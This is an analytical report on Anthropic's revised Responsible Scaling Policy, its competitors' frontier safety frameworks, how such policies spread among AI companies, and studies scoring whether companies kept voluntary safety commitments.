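| Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. | Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in line with its industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this, until and unless it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. |
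| Anthropic has strong evidence about all competitors that have developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable frontier model: each can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, in the spirit of the industry recommendations. | For its own highly capable frontier models, Anthropic will match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can do so. |
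| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a protection that reduces Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than its own equivalent, and that Anthropic could introduce at comparable or lower effort or cost. | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but will not necessarily delay. |

Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its closest competitors are careful. Neither condition holds when several developers are close together and one of them is careless or secretive, which is also when people worry most about a race. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

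Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions based on rivals' conduct from the start, so the larger change is in the default. Under the earlier versions, the safeguards stayed in force unless a rival's recklessness justified lowering them. Under version 3.0, the full standard applies only after Anthropic has found evidence that it is ahead of its rivals or that they are being careful. If Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals, the policy now favours continuing development rather than keeping the safeguards, as it did before.

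OpenAI's policy is closer to Anthropic's older rule. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

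Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets a vaguer condition. It recommends some protections for the industry as a whole, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether other developers follow similar rules, but does not specify how many must do so or what evidence the company would need. All three companies judge their rivals' conduct themselves, and a company that wants to go ahead has a reason to judge harshly.

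In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under the later frameworks, by contrast, a company can treat a rival's carelessness as a reason to keep going. The Charter's promise would remove the race altogether if kept, but OpenAI would first have to admit that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, which few companies would find easy.

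### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In versions 3.1 and 3.4, it changed the threshold for automated research. That threshold also determines when a model counts as highly capable, and so when the promises about delays can apply.

Under version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) replied that it meant the pace. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 2 April, gives an example. If better algorithms and more computing power normally add up to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily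 achieve this. Anthropic also added a second way to cross the threshold: its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, made the test for faster progress harder to meet. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

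If progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5, but AI systems doing research keep it at 10, then progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be. That could cross the threshold in version 3.1, but not the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and argues that a steady pace may well remain steady. That is reasonable, but under version 3.4 a company could rely on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

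The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changed in version 3.3, in May. A model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This probably demands more of the model than the earlier wording, which only required it to help such a team significantly. However, the threshold now includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas before it included only far worse ones.

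In version 3.2, in April, Anthropic strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to a complete risk report. That version guarantees one to at least 200 people, a smaller group, because Anthropic said some information about risk was too sensitive to share so widely. Other employees receive a copy with a few passages removed.

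Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and wrote in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. These revisions clear up some readers' misreading that version 3.0 ruled out such pauses, but they leave the decision entirely to Anthropic.

### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace of AI development, and the careful company could lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

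The worked example in the previous section showed that a careful developer can sometimes give up part of its lead without raising total risk. The argument therefore supports an exception for long pauses in a close race better than it supports removing the general rule.

Critics objected that a developer that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless rival is no longer the careful one, which removes the original reason for keeping it in the lead. Some critics also saw value in having at least one company that had to show its systems were safe. If no company has to, going ahead without proof becomes normal. Governments may also be less willing to impose a standard that its own author does not follow.

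Defenders replied that the new policy gives governments more useful information. Anthropic publishes its view of the risks, describes what the whole industry should do, and seeks reviewers who can contradict it in public, all of which could help legislators. But, as one critic pointed out, better information does not stop a company from training its next model. Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to continue, even if a risk report embarrasses them.

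### Safeguards that one company cannot provide

Anthropic found that it could introduce ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost, but it doubts that it can do the same for the higher levels. It cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most determined operations of the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

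Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build protections against state attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic made the original promise for this case. Its promise to stop did not depend on whether adequate protections were practical. If nobody can yet secure a very dangerous model, that seems to be a reason not to build it. The impossibility of the safeguards therefore does little to justify the new policy by itself, and its defenders have to rely on the first argument, that someone else would build the model anyway.

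Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in before its models became this capable. In February 2026 it reported that governments had instead prioritized competitiveness and growth, and that the US federal government had given safety little attention. Critics replied that a leading developer helps create the political mood it complains about. They argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon useful protections, it should say so as loudly as possible and tell the public that a coordinated pause was possible and desirable. Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 partly met this demand, although he still rejects a full stop.

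### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky says he wanted these policies to make companies work harder on protections, to test practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a central aim. Since nobody had written such a policy before, he expected it to change dramatically. He grants that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself.

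Some people say Anthropic's employees encouraged this impression. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees described the policy as binding, often in reply to complaints that the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Others said people had chosen their careers based on the commitment. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would stop if the safeguards weren't in place. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what or who had relied on it.

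In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic abandoned promises, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. At least one supporter of the original policies has since conceded that the sceptics' view has held up better.

Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, so the change did not break its written rules. But the people who relied on the promise wanted protection against this kind of change, in which a company reconsiders once stopping looks expensive. If a company can revise even its most important commitment, that commitment only states what the company currently intends.

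Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin raised a related complaint with Amodei. Anthropic has a compliance framework for its legal duties, separate from the RSP, and Calvin objected that this framework contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including its support for a California safety law, its strict filtering of biological requests and its delay of the Mythos model. These decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but outsiders cannot tell from them what it will do next time.

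### Thresholds that are costly to admit

Karnofsky also argues that a strict promise can distort a company's judgement. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a long pause, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. He believed the requirements people expected at ASL-4 were already harming Anthropic's risk assessments and its ability to plan.

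The temptation is serious because the evidence is often unclear, and when it permits either answer, a company can easily choose the less burdensome one. By May 2025 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution. But passing such tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon, and a large laboratory trial did not settle the matter either. Studies of this kind take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that it could not make a strong case while it was uncertain itself.

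Karnofsky concludes that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the ASL-3 goal made Anthropic's models harder to misuse because it brought together researchers, engineers and sales staff who had other priorities. He did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of such a policy, so he saw little harm in admitting it.

Weakening the consequence may make a company more honest about whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it also makes the admission less useful. Another way to deal with the temptation is to keep the consequence and let someone outside the company decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

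In stock market listing documents dated 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it was close to the threshold for automated research, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Three days later, after an investigation inside the company, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the company had crossed it, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched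 his own.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

This fits Karnofsky's argument, since Anthropic was willing to admit crossing the threshold when doing so no longer meant a pause. But METR had published its doubts five days earlier, so outside scrutiny may explain the announcement equally well. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to go ahead without stronger safeguards if AI research accelerated dramatically, though the threshold was defined somewhat differently then and the same evidence might not have met it. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold calls for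 security research, monitoring, tests and reports, but does not by itself require Anthropic to stop.

The promise about a clear lead probably does not require a delay either. It applies only if Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model imminently and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Such evidence is hard to imagine while OpenAI and Google are so close behind.

On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had postponed its next round of pretraining. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the postponement, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If Karnofsky meant that no company would slow down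 at all, he was too pessimistic, although a few weeks is far less than the years he thought ASL-4 might require. Version 3.4 of the policy requires neither measure, so Anthropic could end both without breaking it.

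## How safety policies spread from one company to others

Anthropic hoped that its 2023 safety policy would lead other developers to publish similar ones. Many did, but governments were also asking for such policies, and the published policies differ greatly in how much they commit developers to do.

### How one company could influence another

Amodei bases his case for a race to the top mainly on recruitment. Some recruits who choose Anthropic tell the companies they turned down why. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that a few such conversations are usually enough to interest a rival in a practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. For example, a business that gets a safeguard from one supplier might ask another for it, and a journalist might ask why a company lacks something its competitor has. Amodei compares this process to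 Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

If he is right, companies that compete for the same staff should copy each other most, and mainly in practices that outsiders can see. Under this mechanism, a company has little reason to adopt a precaution that no recruit or customer will hear about.

Amodei doesn't name the practices or say how many rivals adopted them, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that the reasons candidates give are always sincere. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a safety practice because they have to fit the company's culture. The rival then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a rival that adopts the practice and still loses candidates may stop listening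 to the reasons they give.

### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic counts this as a success for its own policy and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

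Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measured severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. If its protections could not keep a risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised accountable governance and public transparency. The commitments were voluntary, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said at the time that regulation would have to accompany them.

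Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
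| Joined later | Magic, NVIDIA | 01.AI, Minimax |

Two of the eight companies in the right-hand column, IBM and Samsung, published something other than a frontier safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing AI governance and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

### Imitation and government pressure

The dates suggest that governments mattered a great deal. METR's August 2024 comparison of frameworks covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) added nine more companies in March 2025, just after the deadline in the Seoul commitments, which all twelve had signed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a SaferAI study, reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. If another company's example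 were enough, we might expect at least one developer that never signed to have published a framework too.

However, companies that were already willing to publish a framework may have been more willing to sign. And the pressure can't have been very strong if eight signatories didn't do what they promised.

Imitation explains the first few months better than the Seoul summit does, since OpenAI published its framework five months before the summit. But governments had already held the Bletchley summit by then, and OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR instead of Anthropic. METR still spreads the idea directly. Its *Published company policies* includes example drafts and an offer to help developers who are considering a framework.

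Imitation also explains much of what companies wrote. GovAI says many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The Seoul commitments have the same basic structure, in which a company sets a threshold and stops if it can't make a model past that threshold safe enough. It therefore seems that governments set the deadline, and that METR and the first few companies came up with the design. One company can still raise the standards of others this way, and Anthropic also points to later laws that adopted the idea. But this influence works through officials and doesn't depend on recruits or customers.

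In later cases, it is also hard to tell whether one company copied another. Anthropic says some companies have introduced filters against biological weapons that resemble its own. The Seoul commitments don't prescribe any particular filter, which makes imitation more likely. But several developers found at about the same time that their models might help novices make such weapons, and they could have arrived at the same solution independently. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that this resembles the written "constitution" Anthropic uses to guide Claude, and that OpenAI was under growing scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in.

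Risk reports may be spreading too. In March 2026, GovAI knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way Anthropic had promised. By the end of the year, Mowshowitz was praising risk reports from OpenAI and, occasionally, Google. But GovAI had pointed out that California's law and the European Union's code of practice expect companies to provide much of the same information.

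The EU's AI Act seems to have led OpenAI to cover a risk that competition had not kept in its safety framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it elsewhere, for example by restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. Yet OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its four kinds of risk. That document uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" throughout, so OpenAI probably wrote it with the Act in mind.

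### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR checked which elements appeared in each of the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
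| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements of safety policies that are easier to adopt have spread furthest. All twelve companies say they will update their policies, but four set no conditions for halting development, even though they promised at Seoul to stop in extreme cases. Cohere sets no conditions for halting either development or release.

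The frameworks also cover different dangers. Meta's deals with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic and OpenAI both track. Cohere's is mostly about more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Cohere explicitly leaves out models that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considers the research on those risks too immature.

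### How much the frameworks promise

METR recorded whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each company had committed itself to. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them by importance, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher made the first assessment in each dimension, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

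Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the practices behind those scores would get 54%, three times the median.

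| Dimension | What a framework should do | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Classify known risks, look for unknown ones, and work out how harm could occur | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | State how much risk is acceptable and set measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specify security and safeguards, and check that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
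| Risk governance | Settle who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The gap in governance counts against the idea of a race to the top, because companies don't need new science to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit, and at least one of them has usually promised something similar already. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, but no other company scored above 25% for having such an executive, and eight scored 0%. Anthropic scored only 10% for having a standing committee that advises on risk, while OpenAI scored 90%.

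The companies that compete most directly with Anthropic for researchers did not do especially well either. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored between 12% and 16% on governance, below the median for all twelve companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider frontier companies had the best score. One explanation they offer is that these companies find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

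The benchmark behind these scores is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed what companies had written, so a company with careful staff but a short document would do badly. They also didn't judge the quality of the processes companies promised. Other assessments that also cover research and test results give different rankings. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

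The finding that the policies are worded vaguely depends less on the exact numbers. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. Most rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Many also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, especially against loss of control, where the median score for safeguards was 6%. Most frameworks mention halting, but most also let the company's leaders decide whether to do it.

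Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't easily use these frameworks to predict what a company will do, or to check afterwards whether it did what it said. They think the frameworks are better for helping companies develop their own risk management than for holding them to account. That is a reasonable use, and early flexibility may even help. But it means that twelve companies can adopt a framework without taking on the same obligations.

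### Loosened promises spread too

Exceptions to good practice can spread between companies in the same way as good practice itself. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception that let it lower its safeguards if a rival had none. OpenAI announced a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, added a provision that lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

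In less than a year, all three leading developers had thus adopted clauses that measure risk against rivals. They may not have copied each other, since they all faced the same competition. Stelling and colleagues explain that such clauses are dangerous in combination because a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors are less careful.

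Other promises became vaguer. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside tests and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also removed a specific figure, a doubling of the pace of progress, from its threshold for automated AI research. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have learned something that justified such changes, but neither company gave a clear justification. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length when it dropped its pause promise in 2026.

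GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz thinks broken promises also make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other enough to coordinate. It isn't yet clear that other companies have weakened their promises in response. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but it said it was applying tougher safeguards than before, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*.

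### Whether a careful leader speeds up its rivals

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic develops ever more capable AI to gain the standing to promote safety, and its rivals respond by competing with it on both capabilities and safety. He considers this a bad trade because even the industry's highest safety standard seems to him far too low. Some critics go further and argue that Anthropic's founders were already speeding up AI development before they started the company.

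Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its influence while doing less to speed up its rivals. Its leaders once talked of staying reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead, but by November 2026 its newest model ranked first. That position is justified only if the extra influence from being first outweighs the harm of speeding up the field more, and Amodei doesn't estimate either.

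### Evidence that would distinguish these accounts

An independent organisation could test the claim about recruits by asking researchers at several companies, some time after they were hired, which safety practices had affected their choice of employer. If Amodei is right, rivals should have adopted those practices more often than equally cheap ones that nobody mentioned. People who already have the job would also have less reason than candidates to say what an employer wants to hear.

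Practices that no government has yet asked for can help separate imitation from government pressure. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is probably the best example so far, since it came within days and before the White House accord. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced on 30 November 2026, is a harder test because it takes up development time. If other developers adopt something similar before a law or joint agreement requires it, that would be good evidence for the race to the top. If they wait until everyone has to do it, Anthropic's example may still have helped lawmakers, but it will not have been enough to change its competitors' behavior.

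OpenAI's rewritten framework will help test GovAI's fear. If it drops the conditions for halting development and cites Anthropic's reasons for doing so, that would suggest that loosened promises spread the same way strict ones do. Keeping those conditions and adding risk reports would be much less worrying.

The claim about speed is harder to check from outside the companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, but they may have been reacting to each other or their schedules may have coincided. The companies' planning records would show whether a rival's release led them to shorten testing, bring forward a launch or buy more computing power, and whether a rival's safety measure ever led them to do the opposite.

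## Whether companies have kept their voluntary promises

A promise that spreads from company to company reduces risk only if the companies keep it. Researchers have most thoroughly checked compliance with the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. By the end of 2024, the average signatory had published evidence of doing about half of what it promised. Companies may have done some of the rest without disclosing it.

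### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and assigned no one to check whether the companies kept them.

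Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

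| Commitment | Questions | Average score of 16 companies | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 3 |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 23% | 2 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% | 4 |
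| Publish models' abilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% | 7 |
| Study and reduce risks to society, including to privacy and children | 4 | 55% | 2 |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges and teach people about it | 3 | 35% | 0 |

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

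Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Several later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not compete at the frontier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include most of the leading American developers, averaged 74%.

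Half of the companies make no audio or image models and automatically received the points for marking AI-generated content, which inflates the average score for that commitment. But the eight companies that do make these models averaged about 84%, still higher than the companies' average on any other commitment.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average score is 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. Ten other companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two points out of three.

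### What companies do and what they disclose

A company's score depends heavily on what it has written down. Anthropic, which scored 24 points, earned the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had a programme for this. It lost the point for limiting access to weights because the policy described access controls without specifying that they covered weights. It also lost a point for education because its courses taught people to use Claude and were not specifically for students or workers. It received four points automatically because it makes no audio or image models. Without those four questions, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%.

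A company that protects its weights well but never says so therefore scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. A company can also earn a point by describing a programme that barely functions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security from potential thieves.

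However, at least one company had publicly answered each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker. The low score shows that the public could not find out whether most companies were protecting their weights, more than a year after most had promised to. It does not show that most companies neglect them.

The researchers scored some cases generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In other cases, they were stricter than the companies. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding people who find flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it did not specify that its programme covered its AI systems.

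### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies develop AI, whether or not they promised to do what it measures. The institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and asked the companies 35 questions about matters they rarely disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

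Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
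|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
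| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found no credible plan at any company. The three leaders scored higher than the rest mainly because they do more research and support outside researchers.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and between 2024 and 2026 all four reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI. Several companies did not follow their written policies on whistleblowers. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but enforced an agreement that forbade criticism of the company. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting replacement.

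The grades have the same weakness as the White House scores, and the institute admits it. Its staff rely mostly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell them, and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. They could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades are also not a certification of how safely a model behaves in use.

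Readers also cannot trace the institute's grades as they can the scores in the White House study, which gives a published justification for every point. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Some indicators measure agreement with a point of view as much as safety. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Under another, companies score higher for answering the institute's questions. xAI fell from a D to an F in an edition for which it did not answer them. That edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so xAI's conduct may not explain the whole drop.

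Even so, the order at the top agrees fairly well with other assessments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places in the White House study, and Anthropic and OpenAI also led SaferAI's ranking of safety frameworks. The order is probably more reliable than the exact grades, because a C+ depends on what these seven reviewers consider adequate, and other experts might use a different standard.

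### Promises that companies missed or disputed

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Google had promised the White House a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that this promise almost certainly covered the model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later. On 28 April it expanded the card to 17 pages, with details of specific tests but no names of outside testers, according to TIME.

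In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also complained that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5, although Google had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to disclose such involvement. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the institute and other outside groups had tested the model.

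Google's argument about the Seoul commitments had some merit, because they ask companies to report on their models but do not set a date. The delay still mattered, because the public could use the model for several weeks without knowing what the safety tests had found. Google confirmed the institute's role only after pressure from journalists and lawmakers.

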